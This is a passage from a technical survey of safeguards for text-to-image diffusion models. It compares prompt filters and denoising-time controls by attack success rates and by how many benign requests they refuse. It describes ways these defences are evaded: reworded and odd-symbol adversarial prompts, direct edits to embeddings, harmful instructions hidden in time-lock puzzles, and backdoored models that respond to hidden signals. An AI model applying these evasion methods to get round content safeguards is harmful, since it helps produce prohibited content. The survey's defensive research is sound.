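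Two systems from 2024 work from a prompt's embedding rather than its words. Latent Guard adds a small network on top of the text encoder, using contrastive training to map prompts into a new space where those containing a prohibited concept lie close to that concept and others lie further away. It refuses any prompt that falls too close to a concept on its list. GuardT2I uses a language model to translate the embedding back into a readable sentence, which an ordinary text filter can check. This may turn a prompt that looks like nonsense into a plain description of what the generator would draw.

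Latent Guard and GuardT2I both refused too many legitimate requests. When Lee and colleagues tested them on 3,000 everyday captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, Latent Guard refused 13.5 percent and GuardT2I refused 32.9 percent. Qi and colleagues tested GuardT2I and several older text checks on COCO captions and on the sexual prompts in I2P, a public collection of prompts people posted online.

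| Prompt check | Sexual I2P prompts missed | COCO captions refused |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.0% | 1.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 82.0% | 0.2% |
| AWS Comprehend | 85.0% | 1.3% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.0% | 35.1% |
| GuardT2I | 25.5% | 47.7% |

The commercial services let most of the I2P prompts through, while the two open-source checks caught more of them but also refused a third or more of the harmless captions. GuardT2I's refusal rate differs between the two studies, probably because the teams set different thresholds. The figures for missed prompts overstate the danger because Qi and colleagues count every I2P prompt that passes as a successful attack, even though Stable Diffusion 2.1 without any added safeguard produced a sexual image for only 60 percent of them.

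### The gap between the filter and the generator

A filter that is accurate on ordinary language can still fail because it may represent a prompt differently from the generator. This can happen when a service checks prompts with one language model and produces images with a generator that has its own text encoder. The two networks learned from different data, so they will disagree on some inputs. An adversarial prompt only has to be one that the filter classifies as harmless and the generator interprets as a request for prohibited content. Training the filter on more examples reduces this disagreement but doesn't eliminate it.

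A filter that uses the generator's own embedding avoids this source of error, because the filter and the denoiser start from the same vectors. This is the main advantage of the 2024 systems over word lists. The filter can still misclassify those vectors, because many different embeddings lead to the same kind of image and its training data may have included only some of them. It may also use only part of the embedding, while the denoiser uses all of it.

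### SafeGuider

SafeGuider, a defence by Qi and colleagues, reads a single vector from the generator's embedding of the prompt. This vector belongs to the end-of-text token, which the text encoder adds after the last word of every prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the embedding consists of 77 vectors with 768 numbers each.

Qi and colleagues traced how information flows between tokens through the encoder's 12 layers. In every prompt they measured, benign or adversarial, the end-of-text token drew the most information from other tokens. This is expected, because OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with the vector at that position. They also report that the deeper layers concentrate more on the meaningful words, but the effect is tiny. For COCO captions, the share of attention going to those words rose from 0.813 in the first six layers to 0.821 in the last six.

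Their more useful finding is that the end-of-text vectors of adversarial prompts occupy different regions from those of benign ones. They compared groups of these vectors using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance that is zero when two groups have the same distribution. Prompts containing strings of odd symbols were 0.993 from benign prompts. Prompts that replaced explicit words with indirect ones were only 0.496 from them, so they should be harder to recognise.

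The recogniser is a three-layer network that takes the end-of-text vector and returns a safety score p between 0 and 1. Qi and colleagues trained it on about 80 percent of a dataset of 9,275 benign captions, 8,585 reworded prompts and 2,000 prompts with odd symbols. Training reduces this penalty:

penalty = −(average of log p over benign prompts) − (average of log(1 − p) over adversarial prompts)

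A benign prompt that scores 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the benign group's average, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.3. Because the two groups' averages are separate, the larger group can't dominate the training. A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes straight to the generator.

For any other prompt, SafeGuider searches for a subset of the tokens that is safe but still close to the original. Suppose someone asks a children's service for "a knight with a gory wound in a meadow", which has a safety score of 0.2 (the scores here are invented). SafeGuider first removes each token in turn and scores what remains. The score is 0.5 without "gory" and 0.4 without "wound", and removing any other word makes little difference. It then tries combinations, starting with the tokens whose removal helps most. Trying every combination would take too long, so it uses a beam search, which keeps the six best candidates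 at each step, for up to 25 steps. A candidate is good enough when its safety score reaches 0.8 and its end-of-text vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original. Without both "gory" and "wound", the score might be 0.9 and the similarity 0.7, so the generator would draw a knight in a meadow.

The next table shows the results for sexual content. Nudity removal is the reduction in exposed body parts that the detector NudeNet finds, compared with the unprotected model.

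| Adversarial prompts | Source used in training | Missed by the recogniser | Nudity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Yes | 2.05% | 86.6% |
| Odd symbols | Yes | 1.12% | 93.3% |
| Reworded (I2P) | No | 5.48% | 83.3% |
| Reworded, second set | No | 2.78% | 88.5% |
| Odd symbols, second set | No | 0.01% | 81.7% |
| Odd symbols, third set | No | 0.46% | 82.6% |

The recogniser generalised well to new sources of adversarial prompts, though reworded prompts were harder to detect. On violence, hate and other themes, it missed at most 1.4 percent of prompts. Qi and colleagues report a highest attack success rate of 5.48 percent, but this is the share of prompts that the recogniser missed, not the share that led to prohibited images. They measured safeguards inside the generator by the images produced, so the results for the two types of safeguard aren't directly comparable.

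The last column shows that SafeGuider detected adversarial prompts more reliably than it neutralised them. In the second set of prompts with odd symbols, the recogniser missed almost nothing, but 18 percent of the nudity that NudeNet detected remained after SafeGuider changed the prompts. Some of this may be innocuous, because NudeNet also counts bellies and armpits. A version that simply refused flagged prompts would have produced images for only 5.48 percent of the I2P prompts, whereas the full system produced an image for every prompt and removed 83 percent of the nudity. Changing prompts instead of refusing them therefore made the service more useful but let more prohibited content through.

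The effect on benign prompts was very small. The recogniser wrongly flagged 0.15 percent of COCO captions and 0.70 percent of captions from the collection used in training. The average CLIP score was the same as the original model's for COCO and 0.02 lower for the other captions. At the COCO rate, the service in the base-rate example would alter about 1,500 legitimate requests, compared with the 9,990 it stopped in that example. But most COCO captions describe everyday scenes, and the rate could be considerably higher for medical or artistic requests.

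Qi and colleagues also tested an attacker with full knowledge of SafeGuider and white-box access to the generator. On the third set of prompts with odd symbols, attack success rose from 0.46 to at most 1.84 percent, this time counting only prompts that passed the recogniser and produced nudity. When the attack concentrated entirely on evading the recogniser, 7.34 percent of the prompts passed, but only 13 percent of those still produced nudity. This is good evidence for the defence, but it covers only one set, of the kind furthest from benign prompts. An informed attacker might do better with reworded prompts, which are closer to benign ones.

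An attacker who could edit the embedding directly would find it easier to get past the recogniser. Qi and colleagues found that changing only the end-of-text vector can be enough, although no typed prompt produces the resulting embedding. A hosted service can prevent this by accepting only text and computing the embedding itself.

The method also works with newer generators if the recogniser reads the right embedding. FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024, has two text encoders, so Qi and colleagues trained another recogniser for the second. The recognisers missed 6.44 percent of the sexual I2P prompts. Qi and colleagues suggest that SafeGuider could also protect a generator whose encoder is inaccessible by passing the prompt through a separate copy of CLIP, but this would bring back the gap between the filter and the generator.

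SafeGuider did less well in another team's test. In *PromptSafe*, Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content. A different detector judged 8.33 percent of the images unsafe, compared with 38.19 percent without a safeguard. The rate for sexual content was 11.44 percent. Jing and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but they measured how often prohibited images get through, which is what matters to a service. They also found that SafeGuider added nearly 6 seconds to a generation time of 0.58 seconds. Qi and colleagues report an addition of about 12 seconds, which is a smaller proportional increase because their generator took 65 seconds per prompt.

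### SAFREE and PromptSafe

SafeGuider deletes whole tokens. SAFREE, a method from 2024 that requires no training, alters some of the vectors instead. It starts from the embeddings of a list of prohibited concepts, which together span an unsafe subspace, that is, every vector that can be formed by adding multiples of the concept vectors. It then looks for the tokens in the prompt that bring it closest to this subspace and removes the part of their vectors that lies inside it:

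new vector = old vector − its projection onto the unsafe subspace

In an embedding with only three numbers per token, the unsafe subspace might consist of all vectors whose third number is zero. A token with the vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.7) would then have the projection (0.6, 0.3, 0), and subtracting this would leave (0, 0, 0.7). The subtraction removes what the token has in common with the prohibited concepts and keeps the rest. However, a harmless token can also have something in common with those concepts, and a prohibited meaning can lie partly outside the subspace. SAFREE also adapts how many denoising steps use the correction, so that a prompt far from the prohibited concepts changes less.

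Lee and colleagues tested SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.5 using two image detectors, and counted an image as inappropriate if either flagged it. On I2P, the share of inappropriate images fell from 36 to 9 percent. Results on benign COCO captions were noticeably worse with SAFREE, as FID rose from 32.3 to 37.9 and the average CLIP score fell from 33.4 to 32.0. The tests used fixed sets of prompts, so they don't measure how well SAFREE would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

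Jing and colleagues' PromptSafe adds vectors instead of altering the existing ones. It puts a soft prompt in front of the user's prompt. A soft prompt is a learned vector that takes a word's place in the embedding but doesn't correspond to any real word. Each of the four kinds of content has its own soft prompt, and a gate determines how strongly the soft prompts act.

To create training data, Jing and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite unsafe prompts into safe ones with a similar meaning. They kept 572 pairs in which the two prompts were similar enough and the rewritten one produced a safe image. They then trained each soft prompt using the noise that the denoiser predicts for three inputs: the unsafe prompt, its safe version, and the unsafe prompt with the soft prompt in front of it, called "guarded" here. The penalty for each pair is:

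penalty = max(0, distance(guarded, safe) − distance(guarded, unsafe) + M)

Here "distance" is the squared difference between two predictions and M is a margin. If the guarded prediction is 2 away from the safe one and 5 away from the unsafe one, and M is 1, the penalty is zero because 2 − 5 + 1 is negative. If the distances are reversed, the penalty is 4. A second penalty applies when adding the soft prompt to a safe prompt changes the prediction.

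The results depend heavily on the balance between the two penalties. With 10 percent of the weight on the first, 66.5 percent of images in the sexual test were unsafe and the CLIP score was 26.3. Raising that weight to 80 percent cut unsafe images to 1 percent but lowered the CLIP score to 20.3. Jing and colleagues recommend a weight between 60 and 70 percent.

The gate reduces this trade-off. It is a small classifier on top of CLIP that gives each prompt a toxicity score γ between 0 and 1, and the system multiplies the soft prompt by γ. The average score was 0.99 for malicious prompts and 0.07 for benign ones, so an ordinary request receives almost no correction. When Jing and colleagues removed the gate and used the soft prompts at full strength, the CLIP score in their test fell from 26.3 to 22.6. Scaling the correction also makes mistakes less harmful. The gate misclassified 7 percent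 of benign prompts, which would be unacceptable if the system refused every prompt it flagged, but a benign prompt with a score of 0.6 still gets an image with a partial correction.

PromptSafe reduced the unsafe rate to 2.36 percent on the same test in which SafeGuider scored 8.33 percent. Political content had the highest rate, at 4.48 percent. On benign captions, the CLIP score was 26.30, compared with 26.56 for the unprotected model, and generation took no longer. The method also worked on prompts unlike its training data. It reduced the unsafe rate from 88 to 1.5 percent on an adversarial set of sexual prompts, and from 14.5 to 2 percent on five kinds of harmful content that the soft prompts had not covered.

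Jing and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how PromptSafe worked and could make small changes to the embedding that the gate takes as input. The unsafe rate rose from 6.25 to 11.00 percent. The starting rate is higher than the 2.36 percent reported earlier because this experiment used different training settings. The gate's accuracy on malicious prompts fell from 99 to 70 percent, and its average score for them fell from 0.99 to 0.59, which weakened the correction for the prompts that most needed it. The attack also raised the scores of benign prompts and lowered the CLIP score from 26.1 to 24.6. The result shows how much PromptSafe's protection depends on the gate, which is a single small classifier. However, 11 percent isn't a forecast for a hosted service, because changing an embedding directly is a more powerful attack than anything a user can type.

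### Rewriting the prompt

A rewritten prompt has a practical advantage over an altered embedding, because people can read it and see what changed. Lee and colleagues call their version prompt projection. Ideally, they would replace a risky prompt with the nearest prompt that produces prohibited images no more often than a chosen tolerance, τ. They measure nearness by the angle between sentence embeddings. Nobody can find the exact answer, because that would require generating many images for every possible prompt, so the system uses a language model to propose rewrites and scores each of them:

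cost = angle between the rewrite and the original + α × max(0, estimated risk − τ)

The risk is the probability that a language model assigns to the label "unsafe" rather than "safe" when given the rewrite, and α is the weight on any risk above τ. If τ is 0.1 and α is 5, a rewrite with an angle of 0.2 and a risk of 0.3 has a cost of 0.2 + 5 × (0.3 − 0.1), or 1.2. A freer rewrite with an angle of 0.5 and a risk of 0.08 is chosen over it, because its risk is below τ and its cost is therefore just its angle, 0.5. The original prompt is also compared. If its risk is below τ, its cost is zero and no rewrite can have a lower one, so the cost formula also serves as the gate.

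The system then generates an image from the chosen prompt, and a vision-language model scores the image. If the score exceeds τ, the system starts again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If every attempt fails, the published algorithm returns the last image. A service using the method would do better to refuse instead, at least where an absolute rule applies.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompt projection reduced the share of inappropriate images from 51 to 4 percent on the test prompts from CoProV2, the dataset used to tune it, and from 36 to 6 percent on I2P. It left 97.7 percent of COCO captions unchanged. FID on these captions was 32.46, compared with 32.34 without a safeguard, and the CLIP score fell by only 0.06. The results were similar on two later versions of Stable Diffusion. However, the method uses a relatively large amount of computation, because a flagged request can require calling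 a language model many times and generating several images.

Lee and colleagues also ran four attacks by other researchers on the CoProV2 prompts, and the share of inappropriate images rose from 4 to at most 6 percent. These attacks predate the defence. Lee and colleagues leave "online attacks", presumably ones that adapt to the system's responses, to future work. An informed attacker would have to find a request that the language model classifies as safe and whose image also passes the final check. That should be harder than getting past a prompt check alone, but the experiment doesn't measure it.

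Their theoretical result concerns the cost of safety in general. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any set of images. For any prompt:

risk with the safeguard ≥ risk without it − total variation distance between the two models

If a safeguard reduces a prompt's chance of producing a prohibited image from 50 percent to 10 percent, the distance must be at least 0.4. Making a prompt safer therefore necessarily changes what the model generates for it.

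Safeguards can still leave benign requests unchanged, because the bound applies to each prompt separately and a prompt that carries no risk needs no change. In the base-rate example, even if all 1,000 violating requests were certain to produce a prohibited image, the required change would average only 0.001 over the million requests. Damage to benign images therefore comes from poor targeting. Lee and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and use the theorem to argue for changing only the risky prompts.

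### Disciplined Diffusion

Disciplined Diffusion uses the prompt to decide whether to intervene, but it intervenes by editing the image. Unlike controls that act during denoising, it first lets the generator finish a provisional image, which the user never sees.

The system decides whether to intervene by comparing the prompt with a bank of stored examples. A small network first maps the prompt's CLIP embedding into a new space, in which training has pulled malicious prompts together and separated them from benign ones. The system then retrieves the 11 closest malicious and 11 closest benign examples, and a classifier turns the two sets of similarities into a safety score. Comparing with a group makes the decision less sensitive to a single misleading match. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a harmless prompt's closest neighbour was explicit because the two shared one word, but comparison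 with a larger group cleared the prompt.

If the score indicates a risk, the system divides the picture's latent grid into patches. It adds noise to one patch at a time, decodes the result and measures how much less similar the picture has become to the retrieved malicious examples. A large drop in similarity means the patch contributed to the prohibited content. The system then blurs those patches and leaves the rest unchanged.

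Zhang and colleagues report that, on four collections of sexual prompts, the system removed 96.7 to 99.7 percent of the nudity that NudeNet detected in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images. On COCO captions, its CLIP score was 24.45, compared with 24.56 for the original model. The sexual prompts came from earlier work, so they were not designed to defeat this system.

Several details of the paper make the results on adversarial prompts hard to rely on:

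- Nudity removal on one collection is 99.5 percent in the main results but 92.8 percent in a later test of the system's components.
- In that later test, a version that refused every flagged prompt removed only 74.5 percent of the nudity. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the system flags about 99 percent of the prompts in this collection, so refusing them should have removed nearly all of it.
- The method blurs prohibited regions, but Zhang and colleagues describe sample outputs in which naked figures have become fully clothed, which blurring can't do.

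In a further test judged by Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, 14 to 24 percent of the adversarial prompts still led to harmful images, although the system had flagged at least 91 percent of those prompts. As with SafeGuider, recognising a prompt was easier than making its image safe. It's also unclear how much information the method withholds from attackers, because a blurred patch in a sharp picture shows that the safeguard has acted, and where.

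### Theoretical limits of prompt filters

All these results come from tests with particular prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no efficient prompt filter exists for some language models.

In their setting, the filter's developer can query a powerful, untrusted model during training but can't see inside it. The filter has to run faster than the model, since otherwise the developer could use the filter's computing power to run a trusted model instead. It also has to accept nearly all innocent prompts. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from 1996. These puzzles are quick to create, but solving one takes a long series of computations that can't be shortened. An attacker can therefore hide a harmful instruction in a puzzle inside a prompt that looks innocent. A model with enough time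 solves the puzzle and follows the instruction, while a faster filter can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

Two more theorems apply to filters that are allowed to run for longer, if the model cooperates with the malicious user through a secret or public cryptographic key. Another theorem covers filters that modify prompts instead of rejecting them, as SafeGuider and prompt projection do. Harmful prompts can survive a given class of edits if there is a watermarking scheme (a way of hiding a statistical signature in generated text) that survives the same edits.

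Ball and colleagues proved these results for language models. How far their assumptions hold for image generators is a matter of inference.

| Assumption | Does it hold for image generators? |
|---|---|
| Innocent prompts vary widely | Yes |
| The filter is much cheaper than the model | Usually, although it can afford to run the text encoder in full |
| The filter can't see inside the model | No, if it reads the generator's embedding |
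| The model can solve a long puzzle and act on the answer | Doubtful for an ordinary text encoder and denoiser |
| The model is untrusted | Not usually if the operator trained it, but possibly if the operator downloaded it |

The fourth assumption is the most important. Stable Diffusion's text encoder processes a prompt in a single pass through 12 layers, so it can't carry out a long hidden computation, and a filter can repeat that pass with little compute. The denoiser runs for longer, but it was trained to remove noise from images, and there is no reason to expect it to solve cryptographic puzzles. The theorem would be more relevant to a system in which a large language model reasons about the request before the image is generated, because a filter that uses little compute couldn't reproduce that reasoning.

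Even for language models, the theorem shows only that some models can't be protected this way, and Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof is contrived. They defend such results on the grounds that seemingly artificial weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks. For image generators, the closest practical case may be a downloaded model secretly trained to respond to a hidden signal. The theorems that involve keys describe this kind of arrangement, and a prompt filter would be a poor defence against it.

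Ball and colleagues also prove that filtering a model's outputs can be infeasible, but only when it is hard to tell from an output whether it is harmful. Their example is a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. Nudity and gore are visible in a picture, so this result gives little reason to doubt that an image check can find them. If a violation depends on something a picture can't show, such as consent, the picture doesn't contain the information needed to detect it, and more computing power would not help.

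## Steering or repairing the image during denoising

A prompt check has to predict what the generator will draw. A control that acts during denoising can use the denoiser's own predictions, or even a rough view of the emerging image, so an attacker gains less by making a prompt sound innocent. The controls in this section don't change the model's original weights, so they mainly suit hosted services.

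### Safe Latent Diffusion

The approach goes back to *Safe Latent Diffusion*, by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022). Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a third prediction to the two used in classifier-free guidance, for a text that lists 20 unwanted things such as hate, nudity and weapons. It then subtracts a safety term inside the guidance rule:

guided prediction = prompt-free + s × (prompted − prompt-free − safety term)

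safety term = m × (unsafe − prompt-free)

Here "unsafe" is the prediction for the list. The multiplier m has a separate value for each number in the latent:

m = min(1, S × |prompted − unsafe|) if prompted − unsafe < λ, and 0 otherwise

The recommended threshold λ lies between 0 and 0.03, and the recommended scale S between 100 and 3,000, so m is nearly always either 0 or 1. (The published formula has a maximum where this one has a minimum, but the accompanying text describes a cap of 1.)

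Suppose the prompt-free prediction at one position is 0.2, the prompted one is 0.5 and the unsafe one is 0.6. With s = 4, ordinary guidance gives 0.2 + 4 × 0.3, or 1.4. The prompted prediction is below the unsafe one, so m is 1 and the safety term is 0.4. The guided prediction becomes 0.2 + 4 × (0.3 − 0.4), or −0.2, so guidance now lowers the prompt-free prediction instead of raising it. At another position with the same prompt-free and prompted predictions, the unsafe prediction might be 0.1. The prompted prediction exceeds it by 0.4, which is far above λ, so the safety term is zero and the result stays at 1.4.

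The safeguard is meant to act only where the prompted prediction is close to the unsafe one, but it tests the signed difference between them rather than the distance. If the predictions in the first example fell instead, from 0.2 to −0.1 with the prompt and to −0.2 with the unsafe text, they would be just as close, but the difference would be +0.1 and the safeguard would do nothing. It also acts at full strength where the prompted prediction is far below the unsafe one.

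SLD also has a warm-up period, which switches the safety term off for the first steps to preserve the overall composition, and a momentum term, which strengthens corrections that keep pointing in the same direction. Operators can easily adapt SLD to different policies by editing the list of concepts or choosing among four strengths.

Schramowski and colleagues reported no adverse effect on overall image quality, but later tests found that stronger settings reduced it more. In *Safe-Control*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on COCO captions and measured an FID of 25.2 without a safeguard, 26.7 with the weakest setting and 36.5 with the strongest. The CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 29.1 over the same range.

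Results against adversarial prompts vary even more. Three teams ran SLD on nudity prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a public adversarial set that assumes only black-box access. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that SLD cut the attack success rate from 92 to 24 percent. In *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), the rate fell from 80 to 48 percent. Meng and colleagues, who used the medium strength, saw no protection, with a rate of 81 percent before and 82 percent after. The teams used different selections of prompts, different judging rules and probably different strengths, so knowing that a system uses SLD, without knowing the settings, gives little indication of how safe it is.

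The third prediction also takes time. On Na and colleagues' hardware, a batch of four images took 22.7 seconds instead of 15.8.

### Scoring the picture as it forms

SLD computes its correction from the model's own prediction for a list of words, without checking the image, so the correction is wrong if the model associates those words with the wrong features. An alternative is to apply an image classifier before the image is finished. This is possible because each denoising step already produces a rough estimate of the clean latent, which the decoder can turn into a blurry picture.

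Na and colleagues' method, Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG), works as follows at each step where it is active:

1. The sampler computes the guess at the clean latent and decodes it.
2. A safety function scores the picture. For nudity the score is the negative of NudeNet's total confidence in the nudity it finds. For violence it is the negative of the CLIP similarity between the picture and a text describing violence.
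3. The system traces the score back through the decoder and the denoiser to find how each number in the prompt embedding affects it.
4. It moves the embedding in the direction that raises the score, and the denoiser makes its prediction again.

The update is:

new embedding = old embedding + ρ × gradient of the safety score

For example, with an embedding of (0.4, 0.7), a gradient of (−2, 0.5) and ρ = 0.1, the new embedding is (0.2, 0.75). The method compares the score with a threshold to determine whether to update the embedding at all, so whether it intervenes depends on the picture, however the prompt is worded.

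It would be simpler to push the latent itself towards a higher score, and Na and colleagues built that version for comparison. Their argument for changing the embedding comes from a first-order expansion. For a small ρ, the log-probability of a latent under the new embedding is roughly

old log-probability + ρ × (safety gradient · likelihood gradient)

where the likelihood gradient shows how the model's own probability for that latent changes with the embedding. The second term is large only when a change of embedding both improves safety and makes the latent more plausible to the model. A push on the latent has no such brake, and can drive it towards pictures that score well but that the model would never draw.

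They illustrated this with a two-dimensional example where the target distribution is known. When the safety score ranked points correctly but had the wrong shape, the direct push moved samples well away from the target distribution, while STG kept them closer. On COCO captions, the direct version had an FID of 26.9 and a CLIP score of 30.0, compared with 22.0 and 31.1 for STG and 23.2 and 32.0 for unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4.

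On adversarial nudity prompts, STG cut the attack success rate from 92 percent to between 8 and 21 percent, depending on the settings. But NudeNet was used both to guide STG and to judge the images, so an image that merely fooled NudeNet would have counted as a success for the defence. The violence results are better evidence because STG used CLIP for guidance and GPT-4o judged the images. At the strongest setting reported for newer models, attack success fell from 89 to 30 percent on FLUX, from 88 to 32 percent on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 96 to 23 percent on SDXL, while the CLIP score on benign captions fell by less than one point. Na and colleagues also tried a white-box attack on a fine-tuned model with STG added, and STG helped more than the other training-free methods.

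The main computational burden is memory, because tracing the score back requires storing the network's intermediate results. Memory use rose from 8 to 45 gigabytes, and a batch of four images took 24 to 51 seconds instead of 16. With 16-bit numbers, memory use was 23 gigabytes and a batch took 14 to 35 seconds, with almost the same protection.

Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, returned to pushing the latent. They wanted a safeguard that needs only a blacklist of words and an existing general model, and they described the goal as a reweighted distribution:

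safe probability of an image ∝ ordinary probability / (probability that it shows the forbidden concept)^λ

With λ = 1, an image with a 1 percent chance of showing the concept gains a factor of 90 relative to one with a 90 percent chance. The "energy" in the name is the logarithm of that chance, and its gradient gives the direction of the push.

CLIP or a vision-language model can supply the estimate. CLIP compares the rough picture with a group of forbidden descriptions and a group of harmless ones, then averages the scores in each group, weighting them heavily toward the best match. With a vision-language model, the estimate comes from the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" when asked whether the concept is present. When the estimate exceeds 50 percent, the sampler adds fresh noise to the latent and pushes it away from the concept. An operator can forbid something new, such as a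 celebrity who has objected, by adding the name to the blacklist.

Tan and colleagues report state-of-the-art robustness to adversarial sexual prompts and little degradation of benign images. STG's comparison with the direct push gives some reason for caution, because this design also depends on how well the score is shaped. The fresh noise may help by giving the sampler a chance to find another plausible picture.

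### Separating unsafe evidence from what should stay

When a prompt asks for an underwear advertisement, a correction that pushes the image away from "nudity" may also remove content the policy allows, such as the person, the pose and the lighting. The paper on Decoupled Safety Control (DSC) attributes this to earlier safeguards using the same unsafe concept to define what to avoid, detect whether it is present, correct the image and determine how long the correction lasts.

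DSC is an addition to an existing safeguard. At each step it considers a strongly suppressive correction and a balanced one, and calculates these quantities for both:

- Unsafe pressure is the similarity between the direction of the correction and the evidence of unsafe content. When DSC runs on top of SLD, this evidence is the difference between the prompted and unsafe predictions.
- Preservation demand is the similarity between the correction's preserving direction and the benign evidence, which with SLD is the difference between the prompted and prompt-free predictions.
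- Leakage is the overlap between the suppressing and preserving directions, counted as zero if they point apart.
- Support is the share of the picture or prompt to which the correction applies.

A correction is eligible only if preservation and support are high enough and leakage is low enough. Of the eligible corrections, DSC picks the one with the highest unsafe pressure. If neither correction is eligible, DSC adds nothing and leaves the step to the original safeguard.

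Suppose the suppressing direction is (1, 0) and the preserving direction is (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine, and therefore the leakage, is 0.6. With a hypothetical limit of 0.5, DSC would reject this correction because it would remove too much of what the user legitimately asked for. This rule protects benign content, but DSC may also reject corrections when prohibited and permitted content overlap most, which an adversarial prompt might try to bring about.

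The next table shows attack success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for three public sets of adversarial nudity prompts, and quality on COCO captions. SAFREE removes the unsafe part of a token's vector.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| SLD with DSC | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.7 | 28.7 |
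| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.3 | 31.0 |
| SAFREE with DSC | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 21.0 | 30.4 |

On Stable Diffusion 3, adding DSC to SAFREE reduced attack success on Ring-A-Bell from 27.8 to 3.8 percent. In a test of seven kinds of harmful content, adding DSC reduced the average share of inappropriate images from 15.3 to 8.8 percent with SAFREE and from 17.0 to 13.1 percent with SLD. DSC adds 0.16 seconds per image to SAFREE's 4.94 on an H100 graphics card.

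The prompts came from fixed collections that predate DSC, so the table doesn't show what an attacker who knew the eligibility rules could do. With SAFREE, DSC achieved a better FID than the unprotected model, but its CLIP score fell by a point. A safeguard can therefore move images closer to the reference photographs overall while making them follow their prompts less well.

### Confining the change to a region

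DSC still applies one kind of correction for the whole step. If the prohibited content occupies one part of the picture, *SafeCtrl* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead finds that part and leaves the rest alone, using small modules that run beside the denoiser's cross-attention layers.

The first module learns a few vectors that represent unsafe concepts and compares them with the denoiser's features at each position. The result is a risk map M with values near 1 where unsafe content seems to be forming. The second module computes an alternative, safer output for the attention layer, and the system blends the two:

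new output = (1 − M) × ordinary output + M × safer output

Where M = 0.9, the safer output makes up 90% of the result, and where M = 0, the image develops as it would have without the intervention. Zhang and colleagues trained the first module on only 10 images per concept, with the relevant area marked. They trained the second on pairs of safe and unsafe images using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred image in each pair. These pairs need no marked regions because the map limits where the second module takes effect during generation.

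On the I2P prompts, NudeNet made 586 detections in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 212 with SLD at medium strength, and 55 with SafeCtrl. On COCO captions, SafeCtrl raised FID from 14.9 to 15.2 and lowered the CLIP score from 31.5 to 31.3. When Zhang and colleagues applied the safer output everywhere instead of using the map, detections fell to 48. But on I2P, FID rose from 12.1 to 20.7 and the CLIP score fell by a point, so confining the change preserved much more of each picture but was slightly less safe.

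I2P isn't an adversarial set, so these results don't establish adversarial robustness. Zhang and colleagues call their modules lightweight, but the main results don't include generation times.

GuardPaint, from Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, also works on regions, but it repaints them and then checks its own work. An auditor, which is a classifier trained on 82,000 labelled images, inspects the decoded picture at selected steps. If it sees nudity or violence, it marks the riskiest area, and an inpainting model (a generator that fills in part of an existing picture) proposes five replacements. The auditor then scores each one:

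utility = safety gain × quality check × fidelity check × confidence

The safety gain is the improvement over the unrepaired picture, minus a margin of 0.01, and counts as zero if negative. Each of the two checks equals 1 if the candidate passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose the unrepaired picture has a safety score of 0.30. A candidate that scores 0.80, passes both checks and has a confidence of 0.9 gets a utility of 0.49 × 0.9, or about 0.44. Another that scores 0.95 but no longer matches the prompt gets zero. The system inserts the best candidate into the latent and continues denoising.

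If every candidate scores zero, GuardPaint keeps the unrepaired picture. Dhoot and colleagues present this as protection against harmful edits, which it is after a false alarm, but if the violation is real, the system delivers prohibited content that it has already detected. As with prompt projection, refusing would be safer where a rule allows no exceptions.

Dhoot and colleagues tested five kinds of black-box attack on five models. The rates in the table are examples from their results.

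| Model | Kind of attack | Without GuardPaint | With GuardPaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Rewording by a language model | 8.25% | 1.94% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Automated search | 7.00% | 1.79% |
| SDXL | Token replacement | 5.25% | 3.92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Automated search | 8.25% | 6.99% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Token replacement | 4.25% | 2.44% |

On SDXL, three quarters of the attacks that succeeded without GuardPaint still worked with it, although Dhoot and colleagues describe the result as "near zero". The reduction was good on the oldest model but only 15 percent for one attack on FLUX.1-dev. The rates without GuardPaint came from a published benchmark, so small differences between the columns may reflect how each team ran its tests. Two automated measures of how well images match their prompts stayed within 0.05 of the unprotected models' scores.

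A benign picture needs one pass of the auditor at each inspected step. A repair takes 7 to 8 seconds per step on the older models and about 20 on FLUX.1-dev, and the recommended setup inspects the last two steps. Repairs would slow a service considerably if many requests triggered them, but most requests are benign.

### Adding a trained safety branch

Meng and colleagues based Safe-Control on ControlNet, an earlier technique for steering a generator with a sketch or a pose. The developer freezes the original denoiser, copies its encoding layers and trains the copy as a side branch. The connections from the branch to the original start with weights of zero, so the branch has no effect at first and gains influence only as training changes those weights.

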